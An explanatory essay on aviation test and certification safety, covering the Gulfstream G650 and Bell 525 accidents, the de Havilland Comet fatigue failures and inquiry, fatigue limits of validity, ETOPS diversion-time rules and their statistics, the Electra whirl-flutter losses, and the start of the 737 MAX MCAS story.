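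A better gate could have caught this. The engineers could have checked the explanation that the pilot raised the nose too far against the recorded angle of attack. If the wing had stalled at an angle the model predicted was safe, the model was wrong and the pilot's technique could not be the whole explanation. The missed speeds were a second warning sign. One miss may be the pilot's fault, but when careful pilots keep missing in the same direction, the target itself may be wrong. The FAA's current question about events that nobody has adequately explained applies closely to the two rolls.

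According to the NTSB, an aggressive program schedule, poorly defined roles, and too little technical planning and oversight also contributed to the accident. An in-depth aerodynamic analysis delays the next flight and has no visible benefit if it finds nothing. If nobody is clearly responsible for requesting one, a team under schedule pressure will probably accept the first plausible explanation.

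Even a good review of the flight data could not have prevented the first roll, in November 2010. That near accident was apparently the first direct sign from the flights that Gulfstream's estimate of the stall angle near the ground was wrong. Stall tests at a safe altitude can't measure the effect of the ground, though wind tunnel tests or better calculations might have found the error earlier.

The NTSB asked the FAA to tell manufacturers that maximum lift can be lower near the ground. It asked the Flight Test Safety Committee, an industry group, to work with the FAA on guidance for running flight tests and managing their safety. It also recommended that Gulfstream have independent experts audit its flight test safety management before its next major certification program.

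### A vibration that first appeared at the last step

The Bell 525 accident shows what a review of earlier data can miss. On July 6, 2016, a prototype of this large helicopter broke up in flight near Italy, Texas, killing both pilots. The crew had been simulating the failure of one engine at progressively higher speeds, and the last test was at about 185 knots.

When a helicopter loses an engine, its rotor slows down unless the pilot lowers the collective, the lever that changes the angle of all the main rotor blades together. The outward pull created by the rotor's spin keeps the blades from flapping up and down too far. That pull is proportional to the square of rotor speed, so at 80 percent of normal speed it is only 64 percent of normal.

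In the last test the rotor slowed as expected, but the helicopter began to vibrate severely at 6 hertz. According to the NTSB, its designers had not predicted this vibration. It shook the pilot's arm, which moved the collective and added to the vibration. The sensors that measure the helicopter's attitude also picked it up, and the flight control system responded with rotor movements that helped keep the vibration going. The crew couldn't maintain enough rotor speed, and the blades flapped so far that they struck the tail boom.

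As in flutter, the vibration feeds itself, but here the pilot's body and the control software were part of the loop. It also develops quickly. If a 6-hertz vibration grew by a hypothetical 10 percent per cycle, it would triple in 2 seconds, about as long as the abort call took when NASA's test wing fluttered. At anything like that rate, a knock-it-off call would come too late, as it can with flutter.

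A stricter review of the earlier test points would probably not have caught the vibration, because it had not appeared in them. Smaller steps in airspeed might not have helped either, because the dangerous condition seems to have been a combination of high airspeed and low rotor speed, and the crew was directly building up only the airspeed. How far the rotor slowed, and for how long, depended on the simulated failure and the pilot's reaction. A planner could also vary rotor speed in steps, letting it fall a little further at each airspeed. That is easier to propose now than it was in 2016, when nobody had a reason to suspect this combination.

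The review before the flight had a better chance. The NTSB found that the software simulating the engine failure had no automatic safeguard to end the simulation when rotor speed fell to a critical value, and that the cockpit lacked distinct and unambiguous cues for low rotor speed. A review board can ask what happens if the rotor keeps slowing while the crew is distracted, even if it hasn't predicted a 6-hertz vibration. An automatic exit would have restored full engine power whatever the reason for the slow rotor. It might not have stopped the vibration, but it would have removed one of the conditions that made it fatal.

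The Bell test involved both deliberate failures and adverse effects of systems or software, which are on the FAA's current list of factors to weigh in rating a test. A knock-it-off criterion that depends on a person noticing a gauge, deciding to stop and saying so is weakest when the aircraft is shaking too hard for anyone to read the gauge. The case for an automatic limit is therefore stronger when a hazard could arise more suddenly.

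### The next revision of the order

The FAA wrote the current version of its order, revision C, partly to answer the recommendations that followed the Roswell crash. Tower reported in 2024 that the NTSB had called the response unacceptable because it wanted more on safety management systems, the policies and procedures an organization uses to manage safety as a whole. His team had started on revision D immediately after publishing revision C.

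The FAA had still not released revision D by May 2026. A copy of the FAA's page from January 2026 lists revision C as active. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *FTSW Chair Update 2026* (2026), recorded at the committee's workshop that May, the chair said its subcommittee on safety management protocols was on hold until revision D came out.

The drafts show that the FAA intends to move the risk management process from an appendix into the main text and add a chapter on safety management in flight testing. The chapter would contain suggestions, not requirements. One is that a company consider including in its safety policy a "no vote", the right of anyone on the team to stop a test.

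The sharing of safety reports would change more. Under revision C, the FAA strongly encourages companies to submit them, and the 2024 draft kept that wording. The audience member who had helped write the original order objected that most of the companies authorized to carry out certification work for the FAA don't report, so nobody else learns from their tests. The 2025 draft would require these companies, and others whose risk management process the FAA has accepted, to have a way of sharing reports that bear on certification flights. If something happened in a company's own tests and could happen again with FAA crew on board, the company should tell them.

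Companies worry that such reports will reveal proprietary information to competitors. Under the draft, the FAA would ask a company's permission before passing on a report from a test flown with that company. Unlike the current order, the draft also lists 12 criteria for accepting a company's process, including a record of flying certification tests, a safety reporting system that doesn't punish the people who use it, and a trained flight test safety officer.

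Under the reporting rule, a company would have to tell later FAA crews about events like the two G650 rolls if those events could recur in certification tests. But the Roswell flight was one of Gulfstream's own tests, and the company already knew about both rolls.

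## The de Havilland Comet and damage that builds up with use

The G650 stalls and the Bell 525 vibration happened when crews flew conditions that were new to the aircraft. A hazard can also grow while crews repeat a condition they have flown safely many times. The de Havilland Comet, a British airliner, began the world's first scheduled passenger jet service on 2 May 1952. It had reached its design speeds and altitudes in flight tests without showing the fault that later destroyed it. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing all 56 people on board. In the first, and probably in both, the pressure cabin burst. The danger grew each time crews pressurized the cabin, and flight testing had not increased the number of pressurizations step by step.

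### One loading per flight

An airliner keeps its cabin at a higher pressure than the thin air outside. At 40,000 feet, the Comet's cabin had the air pressure of 8,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the difference was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), about 50 percent more than most airliners used. Engineers call this working pressure difference P. It stretches the skin around the fuselage, with a stress of roughly

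stress = P × r / t

where r is the radius of the fuselage and t is the thickness of the skin. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, give a diameter of 10 feet 3 inches and a skin 0.036 inches thick beside the windows. That makes about 14,000 psi, ignoring the frames that carry part of the load. The alloy broke at about 65,000 psi, so a plain tube would have had a large margin.

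The skin around a window has to carry the load that the missing metal would have carried, and this load is concentrated especially at the corners. Atkinson and colleagues put the general stress there at two to three times the level elsewhere in the fuselage. The cabin could easily withstand that stress once, but every flight applied and removed it, and each repetition could lengthen a crack slightly.

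The higher the stress, the fewer repetitions the metal survives. Engineers often approximate this with a power law. If life falls with the fourth power of stress, for example, raising the stress by 50 percent cuts the life to about a fifth.

Build-up in speed and altitude can't reveal this kind of damage. The cabin withstood full pressure on the first flight to full altitude, and speed, altitude and cabin pressure would have looked the same on the thousandth flight. G-ALYP, the first Comet to break up, flew 339 hours of test and training flights before it carried passengers. At its lifetime average of about 2.9 hours per pressurized flight, that is about 120 flights, less than a tenth of the number at which it failed.

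De Havilland expected the cabin to last 10,000 flights. At the same average length, that many flights would take 28,500 hours, or more than three years without stopping. Engineers therefore have to test the effects of repeated flights on the ground, where they can pressurize and depressurize a cabin quickly. Atkinson and colleagues needed about 65 seconds per cycle, so 10,000 cycles would take less than eight days.

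Fatigue also gives little warning. In the same tests, the engineers had removed the paint and knew which corners to watch, but a crack was usually about a quarter of an inch long when they first saw it. By then, about 90 percent of the metal's life was gone. One crack grew to 7.1 inches and then ran to about 12 feet in a single cycle.

### The cabin test that misled the designers

De Havilland tested the cabin on the ground and went beyond the rules of the time. British rules required the cabin to show no permanent deformation at 1⅓ P and not to break below 2P. De Havilland designed for 2½ P and tested to 2P. The company and the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness requirements, believed that a cabin undamaged by 2P would not fail from fatigue at P.

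De Havilland loaded the test article, a 26-foot section of the front fuselage, about 30 times to pressures between P and 2P, and another 2,000 times to slightly more than P. Elsewhere in its report, the court of inquiry gives slightly different figures of two loadings to 2P and nearly 20 between P and 2P.

Engineers began to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins around the middle of 1952. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed that manufacturers load a cabin 15,000 times to a pressure somewhat above P, to allow for differences between cabins of the same design. By July no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurized flights. De Havilland applied P, or slightly more, about 16,000 times to the same front section. It failed in September, when a crack started from a small defect at the corner of a window. The court gives the total as 18,000 loadings, which seems to include the earlier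 2,000. The company took this total, nearly twice the expected life, as proof that the cabin was safe.

The earlier loadings to as much as 2P had changed the section. Investigators later estimated that the stress at a window corner was 43,000 psi at P. Suppose the metal starts to stretch permanently at 60,000 psi, an invented figure. At 2P the corner would reach 86,000 psi if it stayed elastic, but it stretches and the stress stops at about 60,000. When the pressure comes off, the surrounding skin springs back to its original size and squeezes the corner, which is now slightly too big. The stress there falls by the full 86,000 psi to −26,000, so the metal is in compression.

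On the next normal flight the stress rises by 43,000 psi from that new starting point and reaches only 17,000 psi. It still changes by the same amount on each flight, but cracks grow mainly while the metal is under tension, so the corner lasts much longer. Comets in service had never been pressurized above about 1⅓ P. In this example that raises the stress at the corner to 57,000 psi, which isn't enough to stretch the metal permanently, so the stress still reaches 43,000 psi on every normal flight.

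The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the longer life to cold-working, a change in the metal caused by stretching it. The court emphasized the redistribution of stress, which stretching can also cause. The court called the overloading "at any rate a partial explanation" and said there could be no direct proof.

The test section differed from a real cabin in other ways. Engineers had closed its open end with a stiff bulkhead, which changed the stresses nearby, including around some of the windows that mattered. They had also left out some windows. Nobody knew whether these differences made the section stronger or weaker than the same part of a complete cabin.

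A single specimen would have been weak evidence in any case. Experience suggested that, among highly stressed structures built to the same drawings, the longest-lived would survive at least nine times as many loadings as the shortest-lived, a variation engineers call scatter. If de Havilland happened to test one of the strongest, the weakest might have failed after 18,000 / 9, or 2,000 flights. That is far below the planned 10,000 but more than either of the lost Comets had made, so scatter of that size can't explain the losses without the overloading or the other differences.

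### The return to service after Elba

On 10 January 1954, G-ALYP left Rome for London. About 20 minutes after takeoff, as it approached 27,000 feet, a radio message from its crew broke off mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. It had made 1,290 pressurized flights. Two months earlier, after a door repair, its cabin had passed a pressure test at 11 psi, or 1⅓ P. Such a test shows that a cabin is strong enough at the time, but gives little indication of how many more flights it will last.

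British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) suspended its Comet passenger services. A committee led by Charles Abell, a senior BOAC engineer, brought together the airline, the Air Registration Board and de Havilland. It looked at flutter of the control surfaces, gust damage, faults in the flying controls, fatigue, sudden loss of cabin pressure, and engine fires. Its main concern about fatigue was the wing, because gusts load a wing many times on each flight, while the cabin goes through one large change of pressure. Cracks had also just appeared in a test of a Comet wing. For loss of pressure, the committee worried mainly about faulty window panels, because it had no reason to suspect the cabin structure. De Havilland's engineers thought the 18,000 loadings had removed any doubt about the structure.

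The committee considered fire the most likely cause, and BOAC made changes to address every cause the committee had suspected. The changes included steel plates around parts of the engines to contain a broken turbine blade, though no blade had ever failed. None of the changes addressed metal fatigue in the cabin. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March.

The decision to resume flights was a gate that failed. It rested on a list of inspections and modifications, none of which explained the accident. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory cause. It also couldn't rule out a cause common to Elba and the May 1953 accident near Calcutta, where a Comet broke up in a violent storm. The board nevertheless saw no justification for special restrictions on the aircraft. A flutter team would make the same mistake if it found an unexplained damping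 value and continued with full-sized steps.

A stricter gate could have reopened the question of the cabin by requiring a comparison of the 1953 test section with a Comet in service. Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, knew that overloading the test section might have lengthened its life, but he thought the margin was large enough anyway.

There may also have been time for a better test. When the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's research center at Farnborough, later tested a complete cabin, the cabin failed 67 days after the decision to test it. If the same test had been ordered on 11 January and had gone at the same pace, the cabin would have failed around 19 March, four days before flights resumed. But the RAE worked at that pace after a second disaster and with all its resources, so a test ordered in January might well have taken longer.

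BOAC could also have resumed flights at lower altitude. At 25,000 feet, a cabin kept at 8,000 feet needs only about two thirds of the Comet's full pressure difference. Under the fourth-power rule, each flight would then have used up about a fifth as much of the cabin's life. Flying lower would have given the salvage crews more time, though it would not have made a cracked cabin safe, and jets burn much more fuel at low altitude. By 23 March the crews had recovered only the floating wreckage, the engines, the center of the wing and parts of the rear fuselage.

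On 8 April, 16 days after flights resumed, a second Comet, G-ALYY, left Rome for Cairo. It disappeared near the end of its climb to 35,000 feet, and all 21 people on board died. The aircraft had made 900 pressurized flights, and its cabin had passed an 11 psi test on 15 February. BOAC stopped all Comet flights at once, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. The wreckage lay more than 3,000 feet underwater, and searchers could recover very little of it.

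### The test in the water tank

Ten days after the second accident, the RAE's director, Arnold Hall, decided to load a complete cabin repeatedly until it failed. He regarded this as one of several lines of inquiry. The RAE used G-ALYU, a Comet that had made 1,230 pressurized flights.

The engineers put the fuselage in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a failure releases little energy. With air, the court said, the cabin would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb, destroying the evidence of where the crack began. The water in the tank also kept the weight of the water inside from distorting the cabin. For each simulated flight, the engineers pressurized the cabin once and applied bending loads to the wings to imitate gusts. About every 1,000 flights, they raised the pressure to 11 psi as a check.

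The cabin failed on 24 June, after 1,830 simulated flights, when a crack spread from the corner of an escape hatch window. It failed during one of the checks, but the court thought a few more normal pressurizations would have had much the same result. Algae in the water had discolored part of the broken edge, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before the cabin burst.

| Cabin | Pressurizations at failure | Highest known earlier pressure | Where the failure began |
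|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | About 18,000 | 2P | Corner of a window |
| G-ALYP | 1,290 | 1⅓ P | Aerial window in the roof |
| G-ALYY | 900 | 1⅓ P | Unknown |
| G-ALYU | 3,060 (1,230 in service, 1,830 in the tank) | 1⅓ P | Corner of an escape hatch window |

The tank test left out engine vibration, rough airflow and landing loads, all of which add to fatigue. Percy Walker, head of the RAE's structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the test might equal about 2,500 in service.

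Strain gauges, which measure how much metal stretches, then helped to explain the short life. They gave an estimated stress of 43,000 psi at the edge of the window, two thirds of the metal's breaking stress. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi, but as an average over 2 or 3 inches near the corner. The court didn't think the figures contradicted each other. The designers had not tried to calculate the peak because they trusted tests more than calculations.

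The wreckage confirmed that a cabin failure had destroyed G-ALYP. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two windows for radio aerials. Specialists found fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of one window. Paint marks and scratches on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had struck the wings while they were still attached to the aircraft, so the cabin had failed first.

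At the inquiry, Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer who worked with adhesives, disagreed and blamed the glue that joined the stiffeners to the skin. He suggested that the skin could become 60 or 70°C colder than the stiffeners in a climb and strain the joint. Flight measurements put the probable maximum difference at about 10°C in steady cruise. Jablonsky objected that steady flight didn't represent a climb, and the court accepted that his objection had some force. It rejected his theory mainly because other de Havilland aircraft had used the glue without trouble and because the glue in G-ALYU looked sound before and after the test.

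Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, raised a better objection. He thought it unlikely that two Comets would fail at around 1,000 flights if a typical life was about 3,000. Walker replied that the three lives of 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights differed by a factor of just over 3, well within the expected factor of 9. Tye couldn't name another cause that the RAE had failed to consider. The case for fatigue is strong for G-ALYP because investigators found it in the metal. For G-ALYY, the case rests on the similar circumstances of the two accidents, and the court said only that the same cause was "at least possible".

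This spread also limits what an airline can learn by flying one aircraft ahead of the others. G-ALYU had already made more flights before it reached the tank than G-ALYY ever did. If the weakest cabin can fail after a ninth as many flights as the strongest, then even if one cabin lasts 3,060 flights, another could fail at 340.

### Why the court blamed nobody

Lord Cohen, who led the inquiry with three expert assessors, concluded that negligence had not caused the accidents. De Havilland had exceeded every country's strength requirements, and the Air Registration Board and other experts had shared its belief that a cabin that passed a test to 2P would be safe from fatigue. The company preferred testing to detailed stress calculations, which the assessors accepted as good practice at the time. The court also did not blame the company for making little use of strain gauges.

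Reusing the overloaded section was harder to excuse, because Harper had known that the overloading might have added to its life. He argued that even if it had, the test covered the flights made so far, and those expected soon, by a wide enough margin for the company to rely on it. The court thought this reasonable given what engineers knew then.

His argument had some merit, since the section had survived more than 20 times as many loadings as any Comet had made. But nobody had measured how much life the overloading could add, which could have been tested directly on a second front section without the overloads. G-ALYY failed at a twentieth of the section's total, so overloading, scatter and the other differences had together used up a margin that looked enormous.

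The court also considered small cracks that had appeared while de Havilland was building G-ALYP. Workers had drilled a hole at the end of each crack to stop it spreading, which was a normal repair. The repair was inappropriate here because the stress was high, but the court had already decided not to blame the company for not knowing that.

The court pointed out that when the Comet returned to service in March 1954, only one of its accidents was unexplained. Airlines and governments did not normally ground a whole type after one unexplained accident, and the experts had dealt with every danger they could think of. This is a fair defense of the people involved, but it means that the usual practice allowed full service to continue until a second aircraft was lost. The court saw no reason to criticize the flight testing either.

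### Common mistakes about the Comet

Engineers knew about fatigue well before the 1950s, though people often say otherwise. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* dates the first published article on it to 1837 and mentions railway failures from fatigue in the 1840s. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that an airliner will crash because of metal fatigue. De Havilland had worked with the RAE on fatigue tests of the Comet's wing. But engineers didn't realize until 1952 that a pressure cabin might need more protection against fatigue than the ordinary strength rules gave it.

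The Comet's passenger windows had rounded corners, with a radius of 3 inches, although another common explanation for the crashes is that the windows were square. The two failures that investigators could trace in complete cabins began at an aerial window, in G-ALYP, and at an escape hatch, in G-ALYU, rather than at a passenger window.

The shape of the openings did matter, because it raised the stress at their corners. But when Atkinson and colleagues loaded another Comet, G-ALYR, more than 11,000 times, all 16 fatigue cracks started at rivet holes near the corners, and none at the edge of an opening. They estimated that the stress at the outer row of rivets was about 20,000 psi, half the stress at the edge, but thought a sharp-edged hole might triple it. The rivets attached the reinforcement around the window, so adding the reinforcement also added places where cracks could start.

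Alfred Murphy, a metallurgist who testified at the inquiry, thought the exact starting point mattered less than the general level of stress. A structure can tolerate small imperfections if the stress is low, but the maker has to guard against even the tiniest ones if it is high. De Havilland accordingly planned to use thicker metal as well as redesigned windows.

Some accounts also count the Calcutta accident as a fatigue failure. The FAA groups it with the other two, but notes that the official cause has always been the storm. The Indian investigators had blamed either severe gusts or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in them, and Cohen saw no good reason to doubt their finding.

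### A separate cabin for the fatigue test

During the inquiry, the Air Registration Board announced that it would require tank tests of complete cabins and at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. According to Bent's *Testing the Comet*, modern programs still use two airframes because of the overloaded section. The court also recommended wider use of strain gauges, so that engineers could check calculated stresses against measured ones.

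Even a test of a complete cabin can overestimate its life. G-ALYR's first visible crack appeared at 5,248 cycles, and its first near-failure came at about 6,000, roughly twice the life of G-ALYU. Atkinson and colleagues had applied cabin pressure but no wing loads, and cracks in G-ALYU had grown two to six times as fast. They concluded that the simplifications that make a full-size test practical will probably give a longer life than the aircraft would have in service. A manufacturer therefore can't use the test result as a safe life without a margin, and later limits on service life also have to allow for this overestimate.

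In July 1956, British regulators revised their requirements for pressure cabins. The new rule called for repeated loading of "a complete pressure cabin which has not been used previously for strength test work". A manufacturer could no longer rely on a short section closed off with a bulkhead, or on a cabin that earlier tests had overloaded.

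## Extending and reopening limits after an aircraft enters service

Airliners stay in service for decades, and manufacturers want to deliver them long before fatigue testing ends. Some dangers, such as both engines failing far from land, are too rare to measure in the hours a test program flies. Regulators handle both problems by approving limited use first and extending the limit as evidence accumulates.

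### A limit on the number of flights

Large airliners now have a limit of validity, which is the number of flights, flight hours or both up to which the manufacturer has shown that the structure will not develop widespread fatigue damage. In this kind of damage, many small cracks grow at the same time. Inspectors can easily miss them, and they can suddenly join up.

In April 1988, a large section of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. According to the NTSB, the aircraft had made 89,680 flights, exceeding its design goal of 75,000, but had flown only 35,496 hours, short of its goal of 51,000. Because it made short hops between Hawaiian islands and each flight pressurized the cabin once, an airline that counted only hours would have greatly overestimated the aircraft's remaining life.

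The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) first required full-scale fatigue tests to show that cracking at many sites would not occur within the design goal. An FAA rule effective in January 2011 added the limit of validity, and airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond it unless the FAA approves an extension. The rule also covers many existing aircraft with a maximum takeoff weight above 75,000 pounds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by applying for a design change that lowers the weight below that figure. EASA's *CS 25.571 Damage tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* defines the limit in almost the same words.

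Under Section 25.571, as copied on OMB.report, the FAA may certify an aircraft before its fatigue test is complete. Until the test is complete, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has simulated. If the test has simulated 30,000 flights, the limit is 15,000. An airliner making eight flights a day would take about five years to reach that limit, and by then the test should be far ahead.

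A factor of two is much smaller than the factor of nine between the longest-lived and shortest-lived structures that engineers cited at the Comet inquiry. If the test airframe is typical, the weakest one in the fleet might last only a third as long. The limit alone therefore can't protect every aircraft. Airlines also inspect for cracks, and designers have to show that a cracked structure can carry its loads until an inspector finds the crack.

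The limit marks the point where the evidence ends, and reaching it doesn't mean that an aircraft is about to fail. *14 CFR Part 26* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) treats an extension as a major design change and requires the applicant to show again that widespread damage will not occur. The applicant must use tests and analysis at a minimum, as well as service experience and the results of taking apart heavily used aircraft, if available.

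### Twin-engine aircraft far from an airport

A twin-engine airliner can fly safely on one engine, but the crew then has to reach an airport before the other fails. Since 1953, US rules have kept most twins within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at the speed the aircraft can fly on one engine. To go further, an airline needs special approval under a system called ETOPS, originally short for extended twin-engine operations. The FAA now applies a form of it to passenger aircraft with three or four engines too.

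The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes how the diversion-time limit grew. The agency allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. It later added intermediate steps of 138 and 207 minutes, which are 15 percent above 120 and 180, and then approvals for 240 minutes and beyond. At a typical single-engine speed of around 400 knots, 180 minutes is about 1,200 nautical miles.

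The table shows the main steps. The rates are engine shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over the latest 12 months. An airline has to investigate if its own fleet exceeds its rate. The last column applies to all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine.

| Permitted diversion time | What the airline needs first | Airline's own rate | World-fleet rate |
|---|---|---|---|
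| 120 minutes | 12 months flying this combination | 0.05 | 0.05, or 0.02 once airlines have made the required corrections |
| 180 minutes | 12 months at 120 minutes | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | Approval for 180 minutes | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 240 minutes, in specified areas | Approval for 180 minutes, for any length of time | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Beyond 240 minutes, between named cities | 24 months at 180 minutes or more, including 12 at 240 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

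The required rates fall faster than the diversion times grow. At 0.05 per 1,000 hours, the chance that the remaining engine fails during a two-hour diversion is about 1 in 10,000. At 0.02, the chance over three hours is about 1 in 17,000, and at 0.01 over four hours it is 1 in 25,000. This assumes that the remaining engine is no more likely to fail than an engine in normal cruise.

ETOPS rules try to keep engine failures independent. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines could cause both to fail on one flight, so airlines have to avoid doing the same work on both during one maintenance visit. If they can't, they must use separate mechanics or close supervision, and check the work before the aircraft enters the remote part of its route.

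The airline applies to its local FAA office, which sends the application and its own recommendations to headquarters. After that review, the airline flies the proposed routes with FAA observers. It must also show, in flight or in a simulator, that a crew can handle losing an engine and the normal electrical supply at the same time. The FAA's director of flight standards then authorizes the approval.

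Airlines can also skip the waiting periods by proving their maintenance and flight procedures in advance. The FAA says most approvals since it introduced this accelerated route to 180 minutes have used it. Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to the airworthiness rules, manufacturers can similarly replace service experience with extensive engine and aircraft tests, including diversions of the longest length they want approved. ETOPS began as a build-up in service, but much of the evidence is now gathered before the first passenger flight.

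### How many engine hours a rate needs

Under the appendix, a manufacturer that relies on service experience needs at least 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. The copy on CustomsMobile, checked in September 2026, still has that figure. A twin flying 12 hours a day adds about 8,800 engine-hours a year, so 29 aircraft would reach the minimum in about a year.

A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours is one shutdown every 50,000 hours. If the true rate is r per hour, the chance of seeing no shutdowns in T hours is

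P = e^(−rT)

To be 95 percent confident that the true shutdown rate is no higher than 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the fleet has to fly without a shutdown for long enough that an engine with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of having none. The chance of no shutdowns falls to 5 percent when the expected number, rT, is about 3, so T is about 3 / 0.00002, or 150,000 hours.

A fleet usually has some engine shutdowns. One with five shutdowns in 250,000 hours has an average rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, which meets the requirement, but five shutdowns are also consistent with a true rate of about 0.04. The next table shows how strict the test would be if the FAA asked for 95 percent confidence.

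| Required rate per 1,000 hours | Hours needed with no shutdowns | Shutdowns allowed in 250,000 hours, by average | Shutdowns allowed, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60,000 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 150,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 300,000 | 2 | Not possible, even with none |

The minimum experience is therefore too short to establish the strictest rate with that confidence. The FAA partly makes up for this by requiring manufacturers to list every shutdown and to correct its cause, unless they can't determine the cause or the fleet already meets the strict rate. A flutter team that stops testing when it can't explain a damping value follows a tougher standard.

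A third option combines the early tests with only 15,000 hours of service. An engine with a shutdown rate of 0.1 per 1,000 hours, five times the rate allowed for 180 minutes, would have a 22 percent chance of no shutdowns in 15,000 hours. Those hours can reveal early problems but can't establish the shutdown rate, so the approval depends almost entirely on the tests.

### How an airline loses minutes

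An airline has to report any engine shutdown on its ETOPS aircraft within 96 hours, even one on a short domestic flight. If its average shutdown rate exceeds the rate in the table, it must look for a common cause and send its findings to the FAA within 30 days.

A single engine shutdown can put a small fleet above the threshold rate. Three twin-engine aircraft flying 12 hours a day accumulate about 26,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.038 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the 0.03 threshold for 180 minutes. Partly for this reason, the FAA doesn't revoke an approval solely because of a high rate. If the airline's maintenance or procedures are at fault, the agency may shorten the airline's permitted diversion time. If the design is at fault, the agency turns to the manufacturers.

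In April 2018, the FAA cut the diversion limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 to 140 minutes, as AINonline's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reported. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that some compressor blades vibrated strongly at high thrust under certain temperatures and altitudes, and each exposure added fatigue damage. When one engine fails, the crew normally sets the other to its maximum continuous thrust and may leave it there for hours. A long diversion could therefore cause the remaining engine to fail too.

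The shutdown rate in normal cruise is a poor guide to how an engine will perform under those conditions, so the calculation above would have been falsely reassuring. A short test could also miss the problem. The appendix requires at least two diversions at maximum continuous thrust on the same test engine, but blades that survive two might not survive more. The FAA acted on the engine maker's explanation of how the blades would fail, without waiting for a second engine to fail during a diversion.

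The FAA and its European counterpart then adjusted the limits as they learned more. European regulators let engines with new or refurbished blades fly without the restriction for the blades' first 300 flights (FAA, 2018). A later directive (Federal Register, 2019) extended restrictions to an earlier group of Trent 1000 engines with a less severe form of the same vibration. An airline flying an aircraft with one engine from each group has to follow both sets of limits.

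### The Electra's weakened engine mounts

The Lockheed Electra, a four-engine turboprop, entered airline service in January 1959. That September, a Braniff Electra less than two weeks old lost its left wing over Texas, killing all 34 people on board. In March 1960, a Northwest Electra lost its right wing over Indiana, killing all 63 on board.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated US accidents, attributed both losses to whirl flutter. A spinning propeller acts as a gyroscope, so a gust that tilts it up or down also swings it sideways, and its hub moves in a small circle. Stiff engine mounts make this motion die away, but if the mounts or nearby structure are weaker, air forces on the tilted propeller can make the circle grow. As the circle grows, the frequency of the motion falls. On the Electra it fell to a natural frequency of the wing, which then shook until it broke.

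The Electra had met the flutter requirements of its time, but those results applied to a sound structure. In the weakened aircraft, flutter could begin at lower speeds, including speeds that had previously been safe and at which the crews were flying. For the Northwest aircraft, the board listed reduced stiffness and severe turbulence as contributing factors. It didn't establish what had first weakened the structure of the Braniff aircraft.

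Days after the second accident, the FAA ordered inspections and cut the Electra's normal operating speed limit from 324 to 275 knots, and then to 225. The 225-knot limit reduced the highest dynamic pressure in normal operation to 48 percent of its earlier value. If whirl flutter depended only on the ratio of air forces to mount stiffness, that would compensate for a mount that had lost about half its stiffness. This is a rough estimate, since whirl flutter also depends on damping and propeller speed.

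The FAA chose these limits before anyone knew the cause, and its administrator, Elwood Quesada, resisted calls to ground the aircraft. Keeping it in service was a gamble, but a better one than resuming full Comet services in 1954. Flying slower reduces most of the dangers that could tear off a wing, including flutter and gust loads, whatever starts them, while the Comet modifications could help only if one of the suspected causes was the real one. No Electra lost a wing while the speed limit was in force.

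Lockheed and NASA reproduced whirl flutter with a one-eighth-scale model in a wind tunnel. In its review, Lockheed also found that it had underestimated some loads on the wing. The company strengthened the engine mounts, nacelles and wings, and the FAA lifted the limit for modified aircraft in early 1961. US flutter rules now require manufacturers to consider whirl modes and to show that the aircraft will not flutter after any single part of an engine's supporting structure fails.

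### A larger movement on the 737 MAX

The Electra's condition changed unintentionally, but Boeing changed the 737 MAX on purpose, in response to flight tests. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they create extra lift at high angles of attack. This made the nose too easy to raise in some maneuvers. Boeing added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail.

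The first version of MCAS activated only in tight turns at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, test pilots found a similar handling problem near the stall at low speed. Boeing dropped the load factor condition, because an aircraft approaching a stall may be at only 1 g, and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

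MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 degrees per second, so the original movement took a little over 2 seconds and the new one took about 9. The pilot could stop MCAS with the trim switches, but it could start again 5 seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. Two uninterrupted activations would move the stabilizer 5 degrees, more than eight times the original limit.

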